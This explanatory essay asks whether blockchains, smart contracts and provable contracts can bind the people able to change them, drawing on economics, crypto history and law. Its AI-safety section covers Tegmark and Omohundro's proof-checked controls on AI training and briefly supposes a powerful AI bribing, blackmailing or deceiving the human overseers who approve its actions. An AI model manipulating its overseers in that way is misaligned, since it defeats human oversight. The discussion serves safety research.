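# Can code-enforced commitments bind powerful actors when breaking them pays off?

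## What it means to put a promise into code

A blockchain is a record of payments and other transactions that many independent computers keep in identical copies, so no single company or person owns it. The first, Bitcoin, started in 2009 and handled only money. Later ones, especially Ethereum, also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that hold or move assets by their own fixed rules. The people who built these systems wanted rules that would hold even against participants with the power and the motive to break them. Whether they succeeded depends on people as much as on software, because people write the software, choose which version to run, and can agree to switch to another.

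Suppose Ana has 10 ether (Ethereum's currency) in savings and fears that she will spend it. She sends it to a smart contract with a single rule: pay the 10 ether back to Ana, and to nobody else, on or after 1 January next year. For the first few months she has no wish to spend the money and would have left it alone in an ordinary account too, so those months don't show whether the contract can bind her. Then in June a friend offers her a half-share in a boat at a very good price. Keeping the promise now means giving up the boat, so for the first time it matters whether the contract can stop her from withdrawing the money early.

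The same program can be used to make a promise to other people. Suppose Ana founds a company that issues its own digital token, and she tells investors that she will not sell her tokens for a year. They pay more because they believe her. They need to know whether Ana, or anyone she could persuade or pay, can unlock the tokens early when selling would make her rich.

### Commitment devices

Economists call such a lock a commitment device, an arrangement made now that penalizes breaking a promise later or makes it impossible. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice" and illustrates it with the sale of a house. The buyer values the house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000, but the seller knows the buyer would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit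 $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than it is worth to him, so he would refuse, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

Schelling himself saw the weakness in this. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and the third party does better by accepting, because otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the bet will pay him nothing. One remedy is to bet with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation costs too much. Another, in a footnote, is to bet with a firm whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. A blockchain offers some of both protections. The people who could release Ana from her lock are usually numerous and scattered, and many of them earn money from the chain's reputation for making no exceptions. This makes her release expensive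 but not impossible.

Being unable to give way can also protect the person who is bound. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, which leaves a robber nothing to gain by threatening the manager. He points out that a corporation's "right" to be sued gives it the power to make a promise, because few people will lend to a company that no court can hold to its word.

Ana's lock is harder to undo than an ordinary contract in one respect. The person who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. If Ana and all her investors agreed in June that she should sell, they could cancel a paper contract that afternoon, but the program would hold the tokens until January unless she had written in a way to release them early.

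Ana's difficulty with the boat is temptation. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) found that promises can also fail without any weakness of will. They imagined a government that would prefer nobody to build houses on a flood plain. Its best plan is to announce that it will never pay for dams there, and people who believe the announcement will stay away. But once houses stand on the plain, its best choice is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the army engineers then build the dams. Patents pose the same problem. A promise of protection encourages invention, but once the invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it.

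In the two-period version of their model, the later policy affects what people do later and, because they saw it coming, what they did earlier. A government that chooses the policy in advance counts both effects, while one that chooses when the time comes takes earlier behaviour as fixed. If S is welfare, π₂ the later policy and x₁ what people do beforehand, the second government leaves out the term (∂x₁/∂π₂) × (dS/dx₁). The two choices agree only if that term is zero, either because expectations didn't influence earlier behaviour or because that behaviour didn't affect welfare. The committee for the economics Nobel Prize (2004), which the two men shared, called this the time-consistency problem.

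The people who run a blockchain can be in the same position after a large theft. Users put their money there partly because nobody could reverse a payment. Once a thief has some of it, nearly everybody may think it best to reverse that one payment, including people who would have voted for a strict rule against reversals the day before.

### How a blockchain enforces a rule

The Ethereum developers' guide *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* explains the method the network has used to agree on its records since September 2022, and describes the path of a payment. Suppose Ana pays a shop 1 ether.

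1. Ana's wallet software writes the transaction and signs it with her private key, a secret number that only she should hold.
2. A computer on the network, called a node, checks the signature and her balance, adds the transaction to its list of pending ones and passes it on to other nodes.
3. Every 12 seconds the software picks one validator at random to put together the next block, which is a batch of transactions. Validators are the participants who check and add blocks, and to become one a person must first put down a deposit (a "stake") of 32 ether.
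4. Other nodes run every transaction in the new block again for themselves. If the results match, a randomly chosen committee of validators votes for the block. If any transaction breaks a rule, they reject the block.
5. The first block in every run of 32 slots, a little over six minutes, serves as a checkpoint. When validators who hold two thirds of all the deposited ether have voted for a pair of checkpoints, the earlier of the two becomes final, and reversing it would cost an attacker at least a third of all deposits.

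Sometimes two candidate blocks compete because messages travel slowly or a validator cheats. Nodes then follow the branch with the greatest weight of votes, which lets thousands of strangers agree on one history. A validator who proposes two blocks for the same slot, or casts contradictory votes, can lose part or all of their deposit.

Bitcoin reaches agreement by proof of work. Its validators, called miners, race to solve a puzzle designed to require a lot of computation, and nodes follow the branch that took the most computation to build. A payment becomes harder to undo with each block that miners add on top of it, but no vote makes it final.

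On either kind of chain, repeated checking enforces the rules. A dishonest validator can write a block that pays him Ana's savings, but everyone else will run the same calculation, get a different answer and ignore the block.

Smart contracts get their force in the same way. *Introduction to smart contracts* compares one to a vending machine, which dispenses a snack in return for money and a selection, and includes a short program that sells cupcakes at 1 ether each and lets only its owner refill the stock. Ana's lock is even simpler. Its withdrawal function pays out only if the request comes from Ana's address and the date has passed, and the program offers no other way to take money out.

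The contract also has no access to information outside the blockchain. It can check a date, but it cannot detect that Ana has lost her job or that a thief has copied her key. To respond to such events, it needs an oracle, a service that feeds in outside data, and the promise is then only as reliable as that service.

In a shorter version of *Introduction to smart contracts* for beginners, the developers say that a contract's code "cannot be changed once created". This is true for the people who use a contract as simple as Ana's, because no transaction that she or anyone else can send will alter it. But validators' computers execute the code, using software that the validators installed and can replace. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" and is among the technology's strongest advocates, conceded in *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability* that blockchains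 reduce the need to trust other people but never remove it. He wrote that they still need a layer of human government when the software itself has to change.

### Ways of undoing an outcome

An override is any act that sets aside the outcome the code would have produced, whether or not the rules provided for that act. Newspapers tend to call all overrides "rollbacks", which hides large differences in how they affect ordinary users. The table shows what happens to Ana's payment of 1 ether to the shop under each type of override.

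| Term | What people do | What happens to Ana's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Validators stop adding blocks. | It waits, along with everyone else's, until they start again. |
| Freeze | Validators or a token's issuer block particular accounts or assets from moving. | It fails if her account is on the list. Otherwise it goes through. |
| Rollback | Validators discard confirmed blocks and restart from an earlier point. | It disappears. Ana has her ether back, and the shop has already handed over the goods. |
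| Irregular state change | Developers write a special rule into new software that moves certain balances, and validators run it. No blocks disappear. | It stands, but if her account is on the list her balance changes without her signature. |
| Soft fork | Validators adopt tighter rules that old software still accepts. | It goes through as before, unless the new rules forbid it. |
| Hard fork | Validators adopt rules that old software rejects. | It goes through on the new chain. A shop with old software never sees it arrive. |
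| Chain split | Two groups keep running incompatible rules. | Ana now has coins on both chains, and paying on one can leave her the coins on the other. |

The terms overlap because they describe different parts of the same event. A fork brings in new rules, an irregular state change is one thing those rules can do, and a chain split follows if enough people refuse them. All three happened on Ethereum in 2016, after a theft from an investment fund called The DAO. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that a hard fork moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) reported that every other rule of the protocol stayed the same.

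Whether a fork is soft or hard depends on which nodes reject the others' blocks. In a soft fork, according to *Consensus Rule Changes*, from the developer documentation for the cryptocurrency Dash, upgraded nodes reject some old-style blocks while old nodes accept all the new ones. If the upgraded side has most of the computing power, its branch grows faster and the old nodes follow it without having agreed to the change. In a hard fork, old nodes reject some blocks that upgraded nodes accept. Learn Me Bitcoin's *Hard Fork* gives the example of raising the maximum block size from 1 megabyte to 10. Old software rejects the first large block, and the chain splits. But if most miners reject large blocks, their branch of small blocks becomes the longer one, upgraded nodes accept it as valid, and the fork fails.

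That escape isn't available when the new software changes balances. After the change, the two groups of nodes compute different balances for the same accounts, so each rejects the other's blocks, however long the other's branch grows. A minority that dislikes an irregular state change cannot stop it by continuing to run the old software, but it can keep its own chain.

Overrides also differ in how many bystanders they affect. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) classify them by scope, which can be the whole network, a single asset, a single application, one feature of an application, or individual accounts. They also classify them by who can trigger them: a few key holders, a committee with delegated powers, or a community-wide vote. When validators halted BNB Chain in October 2022 to contain a $570 million theft, they also stopped the payments of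 people who had nothing to do with it. Validators halted the Flow network too, after an attacker created counterfeit tokens in December 2025, but the recovery that followed restricted only 1,060 accounts, fewer than one in ten thousand, and discarded no legitimate transactions.

A rollback uses the same mechanism as a majority attack, in which a thief rewrites a blockchain by controlling most of the computing power or stake that secures it. The two differ in who does the rewriting and why. The participants choose what to call it, and Szabo remarked that the attackers might prefer "enlightened governance".

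### Powers written in beforehand, and rules replaced afterwards

Someone who relied on a promise needs to know above all whether its terms already included a power to override it, and the grid of scope and authority leaves this out. Suppose Ana had added a clause to her program that let any four of seven named friends release the money early, which is a common arrangement. In June four friends sign, and she buys her share in the boat. She has broken no commitment, because her promise was "locked for a year unless four of these seven agree", which is weaker than "locked for a year", and the program carried it out exactly. If the program had no such clause and validators installed new software that gave her the money, the original promise would be broken, even if nobody objected and it was the kind thing to do.

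Many systems have such clauses. Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, reserves in its terms the ability to freeze tokens at "Blocked Addresses". Balancer, a trading application, gave its operators the power to pause its pools for a limited time after launch. Elem and Talmon recount that when an attacker struck in November 2025, the power had expired in some pools, and the theft there succeeded. In newer pools the team still had the power and used it. Balancer kept its word in both groups of pools, but in the first group that meant large losses. The next month, Gnosis Chain instead changed its rules after the fact, through a hard fork that recovered $9.4 million connected with the same attack.

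An override power must be visible to count as part of the deal. Schelling insisted that a commitment works only if the other side can see and understand it, and the same must be true of its exceptions. Investors who paid for a one-year lock without any way of knowing about the seven friends would fairly say that Ana deceived them.

It is sometimes unclear whether a promise written in code has been broken. After a theft in May 2025, validators on the Sui network refused to process transactions from two of the attacker's addresses. Whether that broke a rule is debatable, since validators often have some freedom to choose which payments to include. Their next step is easier to classify, because holders of 90.9% of the stake approved a software upgrade that took the coins back. Chains that let token-holders vote on any change are hard to classify for a different reason. If the published rules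 include a voting procedure with no limits, every promise on the chain has always been subject to a majority voting otherwise, and its strength depends on how hard that vote is to win.

### When a rule binds the people who could change it

Every blockchain has an override group, the smallest set of people or organisations who can carry out an override by acting together. Everyone outside that group is bound by the rules because they cannot break them. Ana, for example, cannot get the boat however much she wants it. The group itself can break the rules, so something else has to restrain it. Schelling described such a restraint in agreements generally, many of which last only because each side expects future dealings that cheating would destroy, and values those dealings more than the immediate gain.

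A rule in code binds a group able to change it only while the group would lose more than it would gain by breaking the rule. The losses are of three main kinds. The first is the effort of coordination, since members must find each other, agree and prepare the new software. The second is the loss of trust, which reduces the value of whatever members own or earn on the chain. The third is possible punishment by courts or by other users, who can abandon the altered chain or destroy the deposits of those who altered it. Once the gain exceeds these losses, the group can be expected to defect, which means breaking a commitment because breaking it has become worth more than keeping it.

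Suppose ten companies validate a chain, and any seven of them can change its rules. A smart contract on the chain holds $30 million that belongs to strangers, and seven of the companies consider taking it. Lawyers, engineers and negotiations would cost them $2 million. They own $200 million of the chain's currency and expect its price to fall by 10% if they go ahead, a loss of $20 million. They also see a one-in-four chance of $40 million in fines, or $10 million on average.

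| In millions of dollars | Taking $30m from strangers | Taking $50m from strangers | Reversing a theft in which the seven lost $10m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to the seven | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Coordination | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lost trust | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Expected punishment | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total cost | 32 | 32 | 6 |
| Does the rule bind them? | Yes | No | No |

The first two columns have the same contract code and, for simplicity, the same costs of breaking the rule. The rule holds in the first column but fails in the second because the contract contains a larger amount. The last column has the smallest gain from breaking the rule, but the rule still fails because an override with popular support costs little. Users who sympathise with the victims barely mark the currency down, and no court objects.

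Each of the seven companies has to find the deal worth joining, so comparing total gains and losses is not quite enough. If one of them owns far more of the currency than the rest and stands to lose by the deal, the other six can pay it from their share or turn to one of the three companies left out. A company that refuses at any price can block the deal only if no other company can take its place. This is one reason beliefs matter even in a financial calculation. Szabo credits Bitcoin's record partly to a "strong dogma of immutability" among its developers, under which undoing a payment never justifies a hard fork, and people who hold such a dogma are expensive to recruit.

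The cost of breaking the promise can also shrink without anyone choosing to lower it. Suppose the currency in the example loses four fifths of its value for unrelated reasons, leaving the seven companies' holdings worth $40 million. A further 10% fall would now cost them $4 million instead of $20 million, bringing the total cost to $16 million. The $30 million that was safe from them a year earlier is no longer safe, even though the contract, its rule and the seven companies have not changed.

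## The view that code can hold where promises fail

The seven companies in that example could take the $30 million because they ran the software and could change it. Some computer scientists, cryptocurrency developers and AI researchers think good design can prevent such changes, so that a rule holds even after the people who made it regret it.

### Contracts built into property

Szabo (1997), in *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks*, proposed building contract terms into hardware and software so that breaking them becomes expensive, or even prohibitively so. One of his examples is a car bought on credit. A digital lock that admits only the owner keeps out thieves, but it also keeps out the bank if the owner stops paying. So the designer adds a way in for the bank that works only after the owner has missed payments for a certain period. The final payment shuts it off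 permanently. Szabo notes that the car should not be disabled while it is moving at freeway speed. With this design, the bank no longer needs a repossession agent, and the owner need not trust the bank to give up its claim once the loan is paid.

Courts and police mostly act after a breach. Szabo wanted more protections that prevent breaches, because people who deal with each other online may live under different laws, and police cannot arrest anyone over a network. He did not think such protections were absolute. He wrote that a vending machine works as long as the money inside is worth less than the cost of breaking in.

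Twenty years later Szabo applied the same reasoning to blockchains. An ordinary web server has an administrator who can read, alter or delete anything on it, so its customers depend on that person's honesty and, failing that, on courts whose power often stops at the border. A blockchain replaces the administrator with "an army of robots, each checking up on each other's work". Someone in Albania can then pay someone in Zimbabwe with very little trust in any intermediary. Szabo calls this trust minimization, which means reducing the harm that participants, middlemen and outsiders can do. It takes a huge amount of repeated computation, which he thinks is worthwhile because computers are cheaper than accountants, lawyers and police.

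### "Code is law"

When most Ethereum users accepted the 2016 fork that took back the stolen ether, a minority kept the original chain going under the name Ethereum Classic. They explained why in their *Declaration of Independence*, dated 13 August 2016. Its principles allow forks that repair or upgrade the technology but forbid reversing or modifying past transactions for any reason.

The signatories admitted that a rescue had "felt right" at first glance. They opposed it because people who can alter a ledger once can alter it again, which puts every transaction in doubt. They also argued that money works only if each unit is as good as any other, and that the developers had made the alleged thief's ether worse than everyone else's. Ethereum Classic's founders asked who had the standing to decide what was right in a community spread over many countries with different laws and beliefs. In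 a later history, Ethereum Classic supporters added that because Ethereum's developers had made one exception, they had a weaker case for refusing the next victim who asked for help.

Arvicco (2016), writing on behalf of the chain's supporters in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, took the declaration's slogan, "code is law", to mean that whatever happens on the blockchain is final there, not that anything a program permits is legal. On this reading, contract law and criminal law still apply, and victims of theft can go to court like anyone else. Szabo agrees and describes how a court could get the victim's money back without changing the chain's rules. A judge would order the thief to send a new payment that cancels out the old one, or have the thief's keys confiscated.

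The dissenters aren't alone in this view. In November 2025 Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who had announced that the fork was complete, published a "Trustless Manifesto" with two colleagues. In it they urged developers to rely on "math and consensus, not on people or platforms", according to Blockworks' *Ethereum’s ‘Trustless Manifesto’ and the return to first principles*.

### Provable contracts

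A blockchain's rules govern only the entries in its own ledger. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed extending such rules to machines such as drones, DNA synthesisers and the chips that run AI. Their device, which they call a provable contract, is a program on secure hardware that allows an action only with a machine-checked proof that the action obeys stated rules. Max Tegmark, a physicist, explained in a talk that "provable" here means the harm should be impossible under the laws of physics, and has nothing to do with persuading a judge (Tegmark 2023, *Provably Safe AI*).

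In *Regulating AGI*, AI researcher Steve Omohundro describes the sequence of steps. Suppose an AI company promises to use no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations on any one training run, the long computation that produces a model. It has used 9.2 × 10²⁵ so far and wants to continue. Each further training step takes 1.5 × 10²¹ operations.

1. Experts write the rule in a formal language such as Lean, in which every term has one exact meaning. The rule says that operations already used plus operations requested must not exceed 10²⁶. It also says that a run which starts from an existing model inherits that model's count, since otherwise the company could stop just below the cap and carry on under a new name.
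2. The company submits the program it wants to run, together with a proof that the program obeys the rule. It first asks for 40,000 more steps.
3. The checker tests the proof line by line. Those steps would need 6 × 10²⁵ operations and bring the total to 1.52 × 10²⁶. No valid proof of compliance exists, so any proof the company offers must contain a line that doesn't follow, and the checker rejects it.
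4. The company cuts its request to 5,000 steps, which need 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations and bring the total to 9.95 × 10²⁵. This time every line of the proof follows.
5. The checker adds the new operations to the count and releases enough digital tokens to pay for them. The chips need a steady supply of these tokens to keep working, so they stop when the tokens run out.

The proof would be routine, because the sizes of the tables of numbers that the program multiplies determine how many operations each step takes, and a counter that only goes up ends the program after step 5,000. A meter that counted tokens could enforce a cap this simple without a proof. Proofs are needed for rules about what a program will do once it is running, such as never opening a network connection, because a meter would detect a breach only as it happened.

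Circumstances change, so Tegmark and Omohundro add provable meta-contracts, which control how people may create or amend other provable contracts. A meta-contract might specify the vote required to raise the cap.

### Why the checker can be so small

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. With only two symbols, there are 2²⁰⁰ strings of length 200, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Someone looking for a proof has to find it among these, while the checker only has to read the 200 symbols it receives. In Metamath, a language for writing mathematical proofs, each step takes an axiom or an earlier result and substitutes expressions into it. The checker makes the same substitution and compares the two strings.

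Omohundro points to a Metamath checker written in 708 lines of Python. In an online discussion, *Provably Safe AI*, he told critics of the proposal about a 350-line checker that verifies all 40,000 theorems in the Metamath collection within a few seconds. A programmer could read either in an afternoon. By comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them.

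The checker also does not need to grow with the system it checks, because the same few hundred lines can test the longer and stranger proofs that a more capable AI may write. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let AI write the program and the proof, "but not the proof-checker". In 2023 they conceded that no AI could yet verify large programs unaided. They expected that to change quickly, since the share of Metamath theorems that AI could prove had risen from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022. AI provers have become far stronger since then.

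### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for code that binds its makers rests on four premises:

1. People can state the rule exactly.
2. Nobody can persuade or bribe the checker.
3. Every action that the rule covers must pass through the checker.
4. Nobody can replace the checker or its rule.

If all four are true, the promise holds however much anyone would gain by breaking it.

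A rule is easy to state exactly when it concerns amounts and dates, as Ana's lock does. On Ethereum Classic, rules are exact almost by definition, because users have agreed that the rule is whatever the program does, mistakes included. Rules about harm in the physical world are harder to state exactly. One critic in the *Provably Safe AI* discussion said that nobody can define "virus", "terrorist" or "help" mathematically, or even write a formula for whether a photograph contains a dog. Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive proofs about such harm.

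Omohundro replies that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and many exist already, such as the US government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A first version could simply put those into a form machines can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he co-wrote, is more explicit about what a proof covers. Such a proof shows that a system meets a specification relative to a "world model", a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. The description may leave things out, provided it covers every effect relevant to the rule and overestimates the danger where possible.

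But too much caution would stop useful work. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an invitation to co-author that paper, asked what specification could block dangerous experiments in a biology lab without also blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist working on screening out hazardous DNA. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said proofs about biology are so far beyond current science that he had trouble describing the gap. The first premise is sound for balances, dates and quantities of computation, but nobody has shown that it holds for biological harm.

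The claim that nobody can persuade or bribe the checker has better support. The third party in Schelling's house sale would take money to cancel the bet, but no payment or threat changes the output of a proof checker. Omohundro contrasts this with the common proposal to keep "humans in the loop", in which a person approves an AI's important actions. A powerful AI could bribe, blackmail or deceive that person, but it could not produce a valid proof of a false statement. The checker may still contain a bug. Simplicity helps here too, because it has let different people write many Metamath checkers in different languages. Testing proofs with several of them reduces the risk that a bug in one will let a bad proof through, as the notes to Levien's *mmverify.py* explain.

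Whether every relevant action passes through the checker depends on what the rule governs. Ether exists only as entries in a ledger, so nobody can spend it without the other nodes checking the payment. But a training run can take place on any suitable chips, including ones a company bought before the checks existed. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore put checks at many points a dangerous project has to pass. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, and blocking any one of them could stop the plot.

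The *Provably Safe AI* review raises a problem with this plan. The chips are supposed to run only proven code, but training a new model means running a neural network about which nobody has yet proved anything. This would be a problem for a rule about the model's behaviour, but not for the cap on training, because the cap's proof concerns the amount of arithmetic and not what the network learns.

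### Can anyone replace the checker?

Critics usually dispute the fourth premise, because the people who installed a checker can often replace it. Szabo replies that the developers' dogma of immutability guards against this in Bitcoin, and that victims can also go to court.

Ethereum Classic's *The Blockchain Protocol Is the Constitution* (2024) argues that users, operators and miners all profit from stable rules and so have reason to preserve them, which makes the rules in effect a constitution. The project also describes its "foundation" as an idea and not a group of people, and says this prevents anyone from capturing it.

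They can also point to their own history. Ethereum Classic's *ETC 10th Anniversary* (2025) recounts that prominent supporters of the fork set up a group called 51Pool to gather enough mining power to attack the old chain. The chain's defenders asked miners to stay neutral, and the attack never came. This is evidence that a determined minority can keep a rule for itself after the majority has dropped it, but it did not preserve the rule on the chain that most people went on using. The minority's rule also depends on the people who maintain its software. Mandiri, Burns and colleagues (2026) have written a pledge for these maintainers, *The Ethereum Classic Maintainer Pledge*, which is the kind of promise that code was supposed to improve on.

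Tegmark and Omohundro rely on physics instead. Their chips would carry sensors that detect tampering and erase the secret keys inside. A company that pried out the checker would lose the keys the chip needs to work, and it could change the rule only through the procedure in the meta-contract. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough energy can destroy any device, and that parts designed to disable themselves give saboteurs an easy target. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), Omohundro added that any security claim is relative to a particular class of attackers.

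Nobody had yet built hardware of this kind, so Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested starting with something simpler, a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would succeed by the end of 2026, and Goldhaber took the bet. Some months later, Goldhaber put his chance of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to have started and none had.

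Even if the hardware were perfect, it would still matter who can change the meta-contract. If five of nine regulators can vote to raise the training cap, those five are the override group, and a company that wants a higher cap can lobby them instead of attacking the chips. If the meta-contract allows no changes, a badly chosen cap will last as long as the chips do. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that "no amount of technical AI safety work will suffice" if the first company to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, can capture its national government.

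## The view that whoever runs the code decides

Many lawyers who study blockchains think that every rule in code ultimately depends on people who can change it, as the regulators in charge of the training cap can. In their view, software binds only while somebody keeps running it, and those who can switch to different software make the final decision.

The law professor Angela Walch (2019), in *In Code(rs) We Trust*, rejects both the popular description of blockchains as "trustless" and the milder "trust-minimized", which is close to Szabo's phrase. She calls them "trust-shifting" because people who once trusted a company's directors now trust somebody else, and she asks who that is.

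The legal scholar Kevin Werbach is more sympathetic to the technology. *Trust in blockchain-based systems*, an overview of the academic debate, lists him among those who think it offers a new kind of "trustless trust". He compares using a blockchain to Odysseus having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without leaping into the sea. Users likewise give up the power to reverse a payment because they expect to want to use it later.

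Werbach borrows a distinction between being unwilling to break the rules and being unable to. Validators are mostly unwilling, because cheating doesn't pay. The victim of a faulty smart contract would gladly break the rules but lacks the power. Unlike Odysseus's sailors, who had wax in their ears, validators can hear the victim's pleas, and enough of them acting together can release the victim from the contract.

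### Kernel and context

Suppose a girl asks her father for a video game and promises not to play it during exam week. He agrees, if the game and the console spend the week in a safe with a time lock. He checks that the door is solid and the timer works, so he no longer has to rely on her willpower. But she could still play at a friend's house or buy a second copy, and he can't rule that out by examining the safe more closely.

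The safe is the kernel of this arrangement, the mechanism that does the checking. The context is everything outside the kernel that must hold for the check to secure the promise. The father could choose a different kernel, such as an app that alerts him whenever somebody starts the game. An alert would reach him only after she had broken her promise, and it would help only if he then acted on it.

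For the lock on Ana's tokens, the kernel is her program and the node software that executes it. The context includes the validators' willingness to keep running that software and Ana's other dealings. In June she could sign a paper contract to deliver the tokens in January and take the buyer's money immediately. Her investors would then have lost what they paid for, even though the lock worked perfectly.

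People can test a kernel far more thoroughly than a context, though even a good kernel needs some trust. Tristan Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to search for bugs in proof checkers. He found seven ways to make the Rocq checker accept a proof of a false statement, all of which its developers fixed, and no such error in Lean's official checker. A similar search could not establish that validators will run the same software next year.

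A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2020) argues that the more predictable a program is, the more confidence people can have in the system and the less they need to trust its developers and operators. This is true of the program as it stands, but people can know exactly what it will do without knowing whether its operators will replace it.

### Operators can install different software

In March 2013 Bitcoin had an accidental hard fork. Nodes that had installed a new release began to keep a different ledger from nodes that had not. As Walch recounts, the developers quickly contacted miners and persuaded some of them to return to the older version, at significant cost to those miners. The older branch then overtook the newer one, and the network returned to a single ledger. The developers had in effect decided which miners gained and which lost, and the people who owned bitcoin had no vote.

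Anyone may propose a change to Bitcoin's code, but only the core developers have the "commit access" needed to put it into a release. In principle, miners and users can refuse to install the release. AEI's *Are Bitcoin’s Programmers Fiduciaries?* points out that this check assumes every group understands what a change does and whether it serves their interests. Most of them don't interpret the code themselves, so developers end up with most of the power.

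Defenders of the system reply that anyone who dislikes a decision can sell their coins or help start a separate chain. Walch answers that shareholders can sell too, yet company directors still owe them duties. A bad decision could also bring the price to zero before the owner can sell.

The power to replace software has limits, though. In spring 2017 major Bitcoin companies agreed on a hard fork that would double the size of blocks. Critics called the deal a corporate takeover, and as the date approached it seemed likely that some miners would keep the old chain going. The companies' fork never took place. In 2013 almost everybody wanted a single ledger and only had to choose which one, but in 2017 large groups wanted opposite things. Operators were free to install different software in both years, so whether a rule lasts depends less on that freedom than on whether enough of them want the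 same change.

### A program cannot state everything its authors meant

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover every situation that might arise. Nearly all important contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on contracts, argued that the owner of an asset decides in the cases a contract doesn't cover, because ownership carries what he called residual rights of control. If a café rents a coffee machine under a lease that covers repairs but not alterations, the machine's owner decides whether the café may convert it to take capsules.

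A smart contract has no gaps of quite this kind, because the program responds to every request, even if only by refusing it. But in a case its programmers did not foresee, it may do something they never wanted. A judge can interpret a badly drafted lease in light of its purpose, whereas a node just runs the instructions. Werbach therefore thinks code makes incompleteness worse.

The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* separates two ways software can let people down. The computer may fail to do what its specification requires, which a proof can rule out, or it may meet its specification when people specified the wrong thing.

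The second kind of failure ruined the holders of UST, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. UST belonged to Terra, a blockchain system designed in 2018, and was not backed by a reserve of dollars. Instead, anyone could swap 1 UST for a dollar's worth of a second token, Luna, or do the reverse. If UST slipped to 95 cents, traders could buy it, swap it for a dollar's worth of Luna, sell the Luna and keep the 5-cent difference. Their buying pushed UST back towards a dollar.

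This worked as long as people would pay for Luna. If Luna costs $80, swapping 1 million UST creates 12,500 new Luna. If the price falls to 10 cents, the same swap creates 10 million, and selling them drives the price down further. In 2022 the public lost confidence in both tokens, and this kind of spiral wiped out about $45 billion of market value in less than a week. Neither token's code had a bug. Holders of UST wanted a dollar, but the code only let them swap each UST for a dollar's worth of Luna, which was fast becoming worthless.

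Terra is strong evidence that people can lose what they were counting on even when a program works flawlessly. It is much weaker evidence that operators ultimately decide the outcome, since the promise failed without anyone overriding the program, and no new software could have made people want Luna. A defender of code could add that the swap rule was public, so buyers could have seen the weakness beforehand.

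In other cases operators can repair the outcome, and somebody must decide whether they should. The legal researcher Primavera De Filippi discussed this question in Vice after the theft from The DAO in June 2016, while Ethereum's users were still arguing about what to do. She saw their disagreement as a choice between the intention of the code and its wording. A judge may set aside the wording of a law if applying it blindly would defeat its purpose. No judge has that power over a blockchain's ledger, so De Filippi assigned the task to the community. She argued that its members can change the outcome and are therefore responsible for whether they do. They cannot pass that responsibility to a piece of code "if they are the one running that code". In her view, if they agree that a transaction is wrong, they have a duty to correct it.

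In Hart's terms, the people who run a blockchain hold its residual rights of control, whether or not they want them. De Filippi is right that this makes them responsible, because validators who leave a theft in place have also made a choice. But that responsibility doesn't oblige them to intervene. They could conclude, as Ethereum Classic's founders did, that a ledger nobody can revise is worth more than compensation for one group of victims. The duty De Filippi describes also depends on consensus, and it is hard to say whose agreement counts. Walch observes that people who owned the currency or had built businesses on it never explicitly approved the developers' decisions in 2013 or 2016.

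### Operators live under laws

Developers and validators are people and companies with offices, bank accounts and passports, so a judge can order a developer to write a patch or a company to install it, and punish them if they refuse.

Individual members of a blockchain's community can be sued, and that prospect alone can change what they do. Walch reports that one of six core developers of Ethereum's software resigned because he was worried about his personal legal risk. This counts against De Filippi's 2016 view that governments and corporations had lost the ability to regulate blockchains because power had shifted to those members.

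Walch would like the law to go further and consider treating the most influential developers as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, looks after other people's affairs and must put their interests first. Walch takes her test from the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who lists four features of the role:

1. Fiduciaries provide a useful service that often requires expertise.
2. They need power over other people's property or affairs to provide it.
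3. They might abuse that power or do the job badly.
4. The people who depend on them cannot easily protect themselves, and the market may not protect them either.

Leading developers fit all four. Most users cannot evaluate the code, for example, and private Bitcoin companies have paid the salaries of some core developers, who may feel pressure to favour their employers. In an interview, *Who were the humans doing things?*, Walch said that such systems need "guardians" with more power than other participants, but that they should be accountable.

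Such a duty might not make a blockchain's rules firmer. After a theft, the victims could sue developers for not reversing it, and people who had since accepted the stolen coins in good faith could sue them for reversing it. Walch herself lists the objection that nobody could tell whether a developer had met the standard, because there are so many beneficiaries who want different things. She also accepts that fear of being sued might drive developers away from useful projects.

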